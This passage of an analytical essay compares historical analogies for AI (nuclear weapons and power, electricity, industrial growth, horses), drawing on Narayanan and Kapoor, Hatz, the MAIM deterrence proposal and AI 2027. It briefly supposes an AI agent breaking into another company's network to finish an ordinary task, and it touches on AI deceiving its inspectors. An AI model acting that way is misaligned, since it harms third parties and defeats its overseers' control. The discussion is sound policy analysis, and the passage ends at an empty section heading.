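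Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for AI and nuclear power "the right analogy". They apply this comparison to one danger rather than to AI in general, namely that countries competing with each other will let companies deploy AI carelessly and so cause accidents. The claim covers only "otherwise benign" applications. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and would need a deeper analysis, though they agree it is worrying. They also exclude cyberattacks on other countries because these are misuse, not accidents.

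Within those limits, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the comparison with nuclear power because of who bears the harm. When a country builds more bombs, it threatens its rivals, who then build more of their own. But a country that runs its reactors carelessly mostly endangers its own people, who may turn against the technology, as they did in many places. So there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless use of AI to do most of its harm locally too, which gives each government a reason to regulate it.

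The 1986 accident at Chernobyl spread radioactive material over much of Europe. AI crosses borders more easily than a reactor does, since companies in dozens of countries may rely on the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could accidentally destroy data on a catastrophic scale, though they consider such concentrated power a bigger problem than the loss of data.

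Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample to their own optimism. Companies competed to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. It is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car did. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media.

There is no double standard in this passage. It rejects nuclear weapons as an analogy for AI for a stated purpose, because they differ from AI in a way that nuclear power largely does not, and it notes that the pattern it relies on has failed before.

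### Hatz's review of nuclear lessons for AI

Other researchers have drawn much more on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it for lessons about governing AI. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works whose main subject was AI risk or governance. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, recommended nothing for AI, or only sought to extend existing treaties or laws to particular uses of AI.

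A writer who thinks the comparison is worthless would rarely meet these criteria. The review therefore shows how researchers use the analogy, but not how many find it convincing.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, which use quite different parts of nuclear history:

- **The early development of a dangerous technology.** Several works examine the years around the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope of keeping a long lead.
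- **International security.** These works borrow ideas about deterrence and competition from the Cold War. Most scholars avoid calling the whole competition over AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which most of the economy can use, and not a type of weapon.
- **International institutions.** Many proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Most analyses also stress that software is harder to inspect than uranium.
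- **Safety rules within a country.** Here the source is usually nuclear power, along with aviation and medicine. One proposal would make AI developers show that certain risks are below a set limit, as operators of nuclear plants must.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to regulate the use of AI, but the last group uses the same source as they do to support rules for the companies that develop it.

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has far more uses than a bomb, private companies lead its development, it is hard to detect, its future pace is uncertain, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks critics overlook three uses of the analogy that don't require close similarity: providing concepts for describing strategic problems, helping to identify what won't work, and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. After 1945, for instance, leading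 figures seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The record of that debate makes an equally bold plan for AI seem less outlandish.

Hatz is right about the first use, which can succeed despite many differences, as a teacher's illustration can. The third use needs more care. The postwar proposals show that governments can discuss giving up control of a powerful technology, but those proposals failed, and their past respectability doesn't make a similar plan for AI any better.

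Hatz's argument fits only warnings based on a difference between the two technologies, such as a warning that inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a program. Pointing out how unlike the technologies are doesn't weaken such a warning. Other warnings depend on a similarity. One of the works in the review argues that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. This forecast requires governments to have similar motives in both cases, so a critic may reasonably ask whether they do.

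Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are unusually open about the analogy's problems. They list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it changes too fast for slow negotiations. They also explain how inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable method yet exists for detecting a dangerous AI. They use the nuclear analogy anyway, partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions are a good reason to choose nuclear weapons as an example, but they don't justify expecting the same outcome for AI.

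### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets aside the comparison with electricity and treats nuclear, chemical and biological technology as more useful analogies. It describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear-armed state dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a country that tries to dominate the world by building superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

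Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat would be credible. A country with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else, so rivals have a strong motive to stop any country from getting there first. They also have the means, because advanced AI requires huge, hot data centers that are hard to put underground, and most AI companies have poor security. The rivals would start with mild interference and escalate if the project continued. The clearest trigger would be a fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help.

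In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that the plan depends on countries seeing how close their rivals are to superintelligence, and that this is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge. A country might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one, and a sudden advance could surprise everyone. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the same problem one of the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy, but still recommends Cold War ideas to strategists who use them judiciously.

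Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This may be a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would work when nobody can tell whether a rival has crossed the line. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds that both an unrestrained race and a system of deterrence could raise the risk of nuclear war, and that it is unclear which would raise it more.

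Other critics argue that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on striking first rather than on retaliation. They call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical" and say that their argument depends on the features of AI itself.

This could be the familiar retreat from a forecast to an illustration. Without the analogy, the argument still has the motive for sabotage and the vulnerability of data centers, so the retreat is mostly legitimate. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that nuclear deterrence succeeded even when its assumptions did not fully hold. This is a fair reply to critics who think that deterrence fails whenever an assumption does. It would be unfair, though, to count the success of nuclear deterrence in favor of MAIM while refusing to count the differences between the two against it.

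### The same differences applied to all three sources

The usual objections to comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also be raised against comparing it to nuclear power or electricity. The table adds the possibility that AI will act on its own, which matters more to pessimists than most of the differences Hatz lists.

| Possible difference from AI | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
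| It has only a few kinds of use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Governments led its development, not private companies | Yes | Mostly, though companies run many plants | No |
| It needs large equipment that is hard to hide | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| It advanced slowly or predictably | Partly, since the first bomb came seven years after the discovery of fission | Yes | Yes |
| It cannot act on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

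The first two objections don't apply to electricity, but the last three do. Nuclear power fares about as badly as nuclear weapons, so these objections don't explain why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer nuclear power as an analogy. Their preference depends on who suffers from an accident, which the table doesn't cover.

How much each row matters depends on the conclusion being drawn from the analogy. The third row is also partly disputed, because training an advanced model takes a large data center even though the finished model is easy to copy. Some proposals therefore treat AI chips like uranium. According to Hatz, supporters of that idea admit that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history is quite like a trained model leaking onto the internet.

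Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the three differences that count against the electricity analogy, though they don't present all of them as weaknesses. They acknowledge that a company can release software worldwide at once, but reply that people still need time to change how they work. In AI as Normal Technology, they also concede that instant release has probably made AI spread slightly faster. As for pace, they say their forecast holds even if AI research speeds up enormously. They agree that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important tasks, and suggest watching for this.

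The possibility that AI will act on its own is a bigger problem for the electricity analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give AI important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones, and they regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. They may be right, but electricity provides no evidence for this, because electrical equipment can't deceive the people who inspect it. They seem to recognize this limit. In their newsletter, they say that their economic and safety arguments don't overlap much, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The history of electricity is relevant almost entirely to the economic argument, so a skeptic can't rely on it to show that AI will stay under control.

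Ethan Zuckerman, who is sympathetic to the normal-technology view, adds in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) that even the makers of an AI can't be sure what it will do. He recalls the day when the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In his forty years of programming, by contrast, the computer had followed his instructions exactly and the mistakes had been his. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that complex models are hard to test, and count this as one reason why hospitals and other cautious users adopt them slowly. This difficulty supports their forecast of slow adoption, but it weakens their comparison of AI with technologies that engineers understand.

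### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the fullest reply from the other side. It was written by Scott Alexander, whose post on isolated demands for rigor gave the complaint its name. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and may destroy humanity.

Much of the disagreement is over whether "superintelligence" means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and can't be measured on a single scale. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people gained this power through tools and AI is another tool, so there is no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use it.

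The reply borrows from a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. A long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. Likewise, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this.

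This is a good answer to the claim that minds can't be ranked, because a vague scale can still have clear cases at its extremes. But the joke doesn't show that AI will ever be as far above us as Mozart was above a shrew, or that people with AI tools would fall behind AI working alone. Those predictions need a different kind of evidence.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, tries to supply examples of AI surpassing people. After computers beat the best chess players, Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together would beat the computer alone. By about 2013, the human no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation. The essay responds that AI has also surpassed people at predicting protein structures and proving theorems, for reasons other than speed. It reports that people's predictions of protein structures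 stalled at about 40% accuracy, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

The AI Futures Project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of something close to an isolated demand for rigor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk have no sound basis because there is no precise model of AI risk and no useful set of similar past events. But they worry that AI will erode social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that either. Their essay also uses past technologies to forecast how AI will spread and how companies will compete over safety.

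They have a partial defense. Several general-purpose technologies have spread through the economy, while no AI has ever caused a global catastrophe, so there is more historical evidence about the spread of such technologies than about AI catastrophe. They also want stronger reasons for policies that restrict people's freedom, which is legitimate. Neither point explains why the lack of a model should disqualify the worry about catastrophe but not the worry about a loss of trust. If they think it reasonable to prepare for a loss of trust without a numerical estimate, they can't dismiss catastrophe merely because its estimates are guesses. This comes much closer to a double standard than their treatment of nuclear weapons does.

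The reply uses a convenient analogy of its own, comparing people who dismiss speculative risks to those who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still seemed to require unproven assumptions. It then considers whether the comparison is unfair, since many scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It answers that people should weigh each danger with the best tools they have, and that great uncertainty isn't a reason to assume safety. The COVID-19 example is enough to support that modest point, but it doesn't show that most alarming predictions come true.

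### The complaint that "AI is different"

*But AI is Different*, a short post on Substack and the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite accusation. It argues that whenever a skeptic cites history, pessimists imagine a future AI powerful enough to make the history irrelevant. If the skeptic points out that people have controlled rebellious populations before, pessimists reply that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien. If the skeptic says that shortages of computing power will slow AI research, they reply that a smarter AI will find a way around them. The post calls one form of this "disanalogy on demand", because pessimists can give an unspecified future system whatever differences from past cases their argument requires.

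If pessimists reject every reassuring precedent because AI is too powerful, and discount good behavior by today's systems because they aren't powerful enough, nothing could reassure them. They can avoid this by saying in advance which differences matter and what evidence would show that those differences are absent.

However, the post is weak as a charge against particular people. It quotes no pessimist making the replies it describes, so it can't show that anyone rejects one analogy and accepts another with the same flaw. Pessimists have also argued for some of the differences in detail, rather than inventing them to dismiss an analogy. The AI Futures Project, for example, wrote a long forecast explaining how AI might improve itself, and critics can check each step. The post's remark that current systems show no self-improvement has also become harder to defend. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*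 reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code, although people still directed the work.

One commenter thought that past technologies are a good guide to how AI will spread, but a poor guide to whether it will take over all mental work. Electricity and television never did this, the commenter argued, but AI has a much clearer path to it. This is the right kind of answer, because the commenter points to a cause that AI has and the earlier technologies lacked.

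The post's author says that historians can't agree even on what ended slavery, so we should distrust confident predictions about an unprecedented technology. Another commenter, which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci, pointed out that the same reasoning should make us distrust anyone who is confident that AI is relevantly like past technologies. Luci concluded that we should be very uncertain, and therefore cautious because the stakes are so uneven. The uncertainty follows, but the case for caution also depends on how much harm the precautions would do, which is very uncertain too.

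Skeptics can make their own view just as hard to refute. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough shouldn't cast doubt on their thesis, because the thesis is about the spread of AI and not its abilities. Their thesis can still be refuted, since they name evidence that would count against it, such as rapid adoption in important tasks. They also say the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

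### Whether pessimists can keep the nuclear precedents

A pessimist who rejects electricity as an analogy for AI because no earlier technology could think has the same reason to reject nuclear weapons, which can't think either. The pessimist would need to explain why the lack of a mind matters less for nuclear weapons before using the Cold War to forecast how AI will develop or whether a treaty will hold.

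There is sometimes a good reason to accept a nuclear analogy for one claim about AI and reject it for another. A treaty depends largely on how governments behave when they fear each other, and the people in government will be much like their predecessors unless AI takes over their decisions. Keeping AI under control depends on how the technology behaves. A pessimist can therefore learn more from nuclear history about governments than about AI.

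Hendrycks and colleagues reject electricity as an analogy for AI and prefer nuclear, chemical and biological technology because these, like AI, could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. They aren't applying a double standard, since electricity differs from AI in this respect and nuclear technology doesn't. They would be if they had rejected electricity for being a physical technology and then used nuclear weapons as an analogy, because those are physical too.

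Pessimists may also use a nuclear analogy without inferring from it how likely an AI catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish speculative risks, where further research might show that the true risk is zero, from risks like nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* doubts that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and suggests that it may need a new one. It then says that AI risk resembles the risk of nuclear war, because both depend on the future decisions of many people. These claims are consistent because the essay uses nuclear war only to illustrate a type of uncertainty.

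The AI Futures Project makes a similar comparison using forecasts from the site Metaculus. A quarter of forecasters there put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and another quarter put it at 40% or higher. If governments can prepare for nuclear war despite such disagreement, then disagreement about AI isn't by itself a reason to ignore the danger.

Some pessimists also question nuclear-style plans that they might be expected to welcome. Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries be willing to bomb a data center that violated an international ban on advanced AI. But *Refining MAIM*, from his own institute, MIRI, explains that such threats require other countries to be able to detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans. A group that used the nuclear analogy only because it sounds alarming would have little reason to examine it this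 closely.

### Offensive cyber ability and the exclusion of military AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's nuclear argument leaves out military AI, and it is much less useful if that omission turns out to be large. The AI Futures Project appreciated their honesty about the omission but objected that the military is central to arms races. The US military relies on models from companies like OpenAI and Google, so a government that fears losing a military race may hesitate to regulate civilian AI.

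Two works from 2026 support this objection. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships in which defense contractors and leading AI companies build military tools on the companies' most advanced models. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its best model for "all lawful purposes".

A nuclear power station is visibly different from a warhead, but the same AI model could write a company's software and help attack another country's networks. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal. Because one model can serve both purposes, nobody can use the comparison with nuclear power to classify a general-purpose model as a civilian technology and treat weapons as someone else's responsibility. This doesn't refute the comparison, which never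 covered military AI or cyberattacks.

Skill at cyberattacks bears more directly on another claim in the essay, that AI's ability to find security flaws tends to favor defenders, who can search their own systems first. Narayanan and Kapoor use this claim to argue against nonproliferation, though they add that the balance could change. Evidence that AI can break into networks isn't enough to show that the balance has changed, because the same skill helps defenders find their own flaws. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it, so a critic should ask whether attackers can exploit new flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

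An AI with cyber abilities could also attack someone by accident. Suppose an agent broke into another company's network because that was the quickest way to finish an ordinary task. No army would have ordered the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably call it misalignment, so it would fall outside their claim about accidents. But the careless developer wouldn't bear most of the harm.

This would weaken the comparison with nuclear power more if the victim and the developer were in different countries. If both companies are in the same country, its government has a reason and the power to step in, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It would have much less power over a foreign developer whose agent did the same thing.

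## Lessons drawn from the Industrial Revolution and electrification

Anyone planning for AI also needs to know how fast and how much it will change the economy. Both sides look to economic history and draw opposite lessons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, point out that factories took decades to benefit from electricity. Robin Hanson and others who take very fast growth seriously point out that the world economy has already sped up enormously, probably more than once.

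### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

The evidence for slow change comes mainly from the economic historian Paul David. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite his finding that electric power had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station in the early 1880s.

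Owners had built their factories around a steam engine or water wheel that turned long overhead shafts, with belts carrying the power down to each machine. At first they only added electric motors to this system, often using one motor to drive a group of machines. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

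David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show how abruptly productivity gains arrived in American manufacturing. For about three decades, manufacturers' output relative to the labor and capital they used grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, this ratio grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups.

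The delay had several causes. Old factories still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Power from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Labor also became expensive once war and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and employers reorganized their workforces along with their buildings. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation of the surge.

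AI doesn't share all of these causes. A law firm can start using a chatbot without rebuilding its offices. Narayanan and Kapoor think the more important obstacle is that people and organizations change slowly. Much of a company's knowledge isn't written down, so each company has to find out for itself how to use AI, and it has to be careful where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because of this need for caution. This is a plausible case for delay, but it doesn't show that the delay will be close to forty years, because much of electrification's forty years was spent waiting for old factories to wear out and for power to get cheap.

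Around 1990, David compared computers with electric motors to argue that people were giving up on computers too early, but he warned against using electricity's timetable to predict the computer's. His example can also encourage people who expect dramatic change, since the wait for electricity's benefits ended in a boom.

### Jumps in the growth rate

Hanson looks at a much longer period. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each new era therefore grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If AI started another era with a jump of the same size, Hanson writes, the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and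 by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months.)

A forecast of economic growth depends heavily on how one models past growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. One model adds up four economies that each grow at a steady rate. The other combines three, and lets each new economy either displace the old one or work alongside it.

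| Era | Doubling time when four economies are added | Doubling time when three are blended |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if a past jump is repeated | From under 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. Yet one allows for a next era in which the economy doubles every four years, which would be very fast growth but much slower than the forecast of doubling every two weeks. Hanson prefers the blended model, which also implies that the new era should have arrived by 1996.

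The data are also poor. Most early output figures are really guesses about population. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had written a highly mathematical paper on the subject admitted that the data are so bad that the mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, makes a stronger case because he explains the historical pattern as well as describing it. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson asks whether it could grow by 30% a year, doubling every two or three. For most of history, he argues, new ideas such as better farming methods let more people survive, and more people had more ideas, so growth kept accelerating. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children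 as they got richer. Growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts.

AI could restore the loop if new ideas led to more AI systems and those systems had more ideas. Davidson uses laptops to show why replacing workers matters. The first billion extra laptops would make people more productive, but the tenth billion would achieve little, because there would be nobody left to use them. If AI could use the laptops, that limit would disappear. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds on this analysis.

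Davidson considers the historical evidence inconclusive. Most research on long-run growth explains the Industrial Revolution as a one-time change, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration. He sees a 10% or greater chance of explosive growth this century, and a 25% or greater chance that growth slows until the economy doubles only every 50 years or so. Someone could accept both figures and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will probably take decades to transform the economy, which they consider the median outcome.

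Davidson also mentions that electrification took about 70 years in Britain and the United States, and would have taken 7 if growth had been ten times as fast. This comparison illustrates what explosive growth would be like, but it can't show that people would adopt AI that quickly, since rapid adoption is part of what he means by explosive growth.

The two histories are compatible. Hanson agrees that even spectacular inventions usually leave the overall growth rate unchanged, and he finds no trace of any particular technology in the growth figures since 1950. To use the great jumps in growth as a forecast, he has to explain why AI is more like farming than like the computer. He argues that human time is the one thing the whole economy is short of, and that machines as capable as people could supply it without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when machines make one kind of work cheap,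 people move to work that machines can't yet do. Which history applies depends on whether AI will leave people any work that matters, and we can't determine that from either history.

### The survey that found 40% of adults using AI

A smaller dispute, over a single survey, better tests whether either side applies a double standard. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults within three years. This comparison seems to count against the view that AI will spread slowly.

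Narayanan and Kapoor made two objections to the comparison. Most of the 40% used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Also, a personal computer was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. They concluded that, depending on the measure, AI may well have spread much more slowly than the PC.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hours of use matter, since a person who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts as a user just like a programmer who works with it all day. They hold their own favorite example to the same standard, because electricity's share of factory power measures how much owners used it, not how many had tried it. But they give no figure for the hours people spent on early PCs, many of which probably sat unused. Without that figure, they can say the comparison is unclear, but they have no basis for suggesting that AI adoption was slower.

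The point about price is weaker. Adjusting for AI's low price makes sense when asking whether people have become quicker to adopt new tools. But a forecast of how soon AI will change the economy needs no such adjustment, because the low price is one of the reasons to expect fast change. The AI Futures Project says much the same. Even if people will use AI more only because it is so cheap, they will still be using it more.

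The objection about price also applies to the comparison with electricity. Rebuilding a factory cost far more than buying a PC, so if AI's low price makes the PC a poor guide to how AI will spread, it makes factory electrification a worse one.

This would be a double standard if Narayanan and Kapoor had ignored the problem, but they partly answer it by arguing that people are slow to change how they work. Their correction therefore improves the measurement in part, but it also partly answers a different question. They treat the two technologies unevenly, though not clearly unfairly. They need better evidence that cheap access matters as little as they think.

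One example in AI as Normal Technology may weaken its comparison between AI and electrification. The paper reports that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, and it cites this as a sign of slow adoption. But it also says that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI had removed the obstacle for everyone with one update, which no electric company could have done for the nation's factories.

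The AI Futures Project also argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is true, but Amazon took many years to build the warehouses that make those few minutes possible, so the example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The project also predicts that hours of use will rise quickly, which may be right but doesn't show that adoption has already been fast.

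Its own figures have the flaw that Narayanan and Kapoor found in the 40%. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Neither figure shows how often these doctors and legal professionals used AI, or for what. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. A pessimist who accepts the 76% without asking how the researchers counted but picks apart the 12% is applying a double standard, as is a skeptic who does the reverse.

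The AI Futures Project has a better argument about who adopts AI. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, but that the pace depends on the boldest users. AI companies face few rules and know the technology well. If AI speeds up their research, slow adoption by hospitals won't matter much at first. This is a real difference between AI and electricity, and the argument doesn't depend on the survey.

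To settle the dispute over the survey, researchers would have to measure PCs and AI in the same way at the same age. The most useful measure would be the share of work hours in which people used each technology three years after its release. Spending figures would also help, though they would understate the use of free chatbots. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matches each stage of a technology's spread to a kind of evidence: benchmarks for new methods, trials with real workers for products, surveys for early use, and economic statistics for the final stage, when organizations adapt. Much of the dispute comes from using evidence about one stage to draw conclusions about another.

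### Wartime factories and robot factories

People who expect fast change should have to meet the same standard. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI takes charge of factory construction in 2028. By the end of that year, the new factories produce a million robots a month, and the robot economy could double in about a year even without outside help.

The scenario supports this with several comparisons. During the Second World War, car factories switched to making planes and tanks. A car plant today produces about its own weight in vehicles within a year. Insects and plants can double their numbers in weeks, and bacteria in hours. Economic growth has already accelerated by several orders of magnitude over human history.

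Wartime production shows that industry can change direction quickly when a government insists on it. But the government was a guaranteed buyer, and factories were mostly making things that engineers already knew how to build. Even with these advantages, Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, begun in 1941, didn't reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944. In the scenario, robots arrive sooner because superintelligence manages the work. If so, most of the support for the forecast comes from the assumption about superintelligence, and very little from the war.

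The car factory is an even weaker comparison. To reproduce itself, a factory would have to make presses, wiring, computer chips and a building, not just cars. The scenario presents the figure only as a rough reference point and describes the whole subject as hard to predict. Its examples from biology are enough to show the modest point that fast reproduction is physically possible.

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the double standard of dismissing slow factories and regulation as outdated while relying on historical examples of fast change. It rejects the example of hospital software because a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking the hospital to buy anything. That reason doesn't apply to factories, and the project acknowledges that industry has more barriers. In its scenario, governments waive regulations in special zones because they are in an arms race, but new medicines still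 move through the regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

The scenario can be accused of choosing convenient analogies. Its reference points include bacteria that double in hours but not factory electrification, an obvious precedent for rebuilding industry around a new technology. Readers therefore don't learn that some factory owners kept their old shafts and belts for decades.

Others who take rapid growth seriously are more cautious about factories. Forethought, a research group whose work on the subject *AI 2027* recommends, says in *The Industrial Explosion* that a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to produce millions of robots even after perfecting the design. It concludes that industry will speed up later than AI research and more slowly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) take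 the kind of approach the *AI 2027* scenario needed, estimating future robot production from the record of other products, the time it takes to build factories, and the supply of parts.

The case for fast progress in AI itself doesn't depend on how quickly industry adopts it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates obstacles to better AI, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to using it, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. The scenario mainly disputes the first kind, arguing that smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers. Its supplements forecast the speed of AI research by estimating how long people would need to reach each milestone unaided, and then how much AI would shorten that time. Critics can dispute those estimates, but the time it takes to build factories isn't evidence against them.

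### New jobs, stagnant wages and the fate of horses

People use the same history to draw three quite different lessons about work.

The reassuring lesson is that machines have always destroyed some jobs and created others. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook this way and gives the example of the engine, which displaced farm workers but led to long-run growth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They also acknowledge that copywriters and translators have already lost a good deal of work.

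Real wages in early industrial Britain barely grew for about fifty years while factory owners prospered. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, and economists who worry about inequality, such as Carl Benedikt Frey, cite it as a warning about AI. The warning is compatible with the reassuring lesson that mechanization eventually made workers far richer, but a weaver who lost a living in 1810 didn't survive to see those gains. Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as evidence that workers will gain from AI should also mention how long the gains might take.

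In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that workers could lose their place in the economy as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. The obvious objection is that people are much more adaptable than horses. Horses provided only strength, so they had no other use once engines became stronger and cheaper.

The objection holds as long as machines leave something for people to do. But the history of horses shows why past recoveries may not be a reliable guide. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because goods had to be carried to and from the station. By 1890, there were decades of evidence that steam was good for horses' employment. The number of working horses fell only after trucks and tractors could do the remaining jobs as well.

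Hanson's account in IEEE Spectrum covers both gains and losses for workers. He imagines the economy's tasks as a landscape, with the most human tasks on high ground and those that machines do better under the sea. As the water rises, machines take over the tasks on the shore but make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and designers. So far the gains have mostly been larger than the losses. However, if much of the remaining land is a wide plateau, a small further rise could flood nearly all of it, leaving most people unable to live on their wages.

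Whether workers resemble Hanson's machinists or Leontief's horses therefore depends on how many tasks AI can take over. A skeptic may reject the horse analogy because people can always find new tasks, and a pessimist may reject the record of new jobs because AI will do everything. Both are making an assumption about whether there will be work left for people, and both need evidence about AI to support it.

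The comparison with horses has a second flaw, which matters even if AI takes every job. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Hanson expects owners of land and machines to become extremely rich, and thinks a small part of this wealth would let everyone live comfortably. But someone who owns nothing would depend on the generosity of owners or voters, so the difference between people and horses is reassuring only if people keep enough political power to claim a share.

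### What the figures show by late 2026

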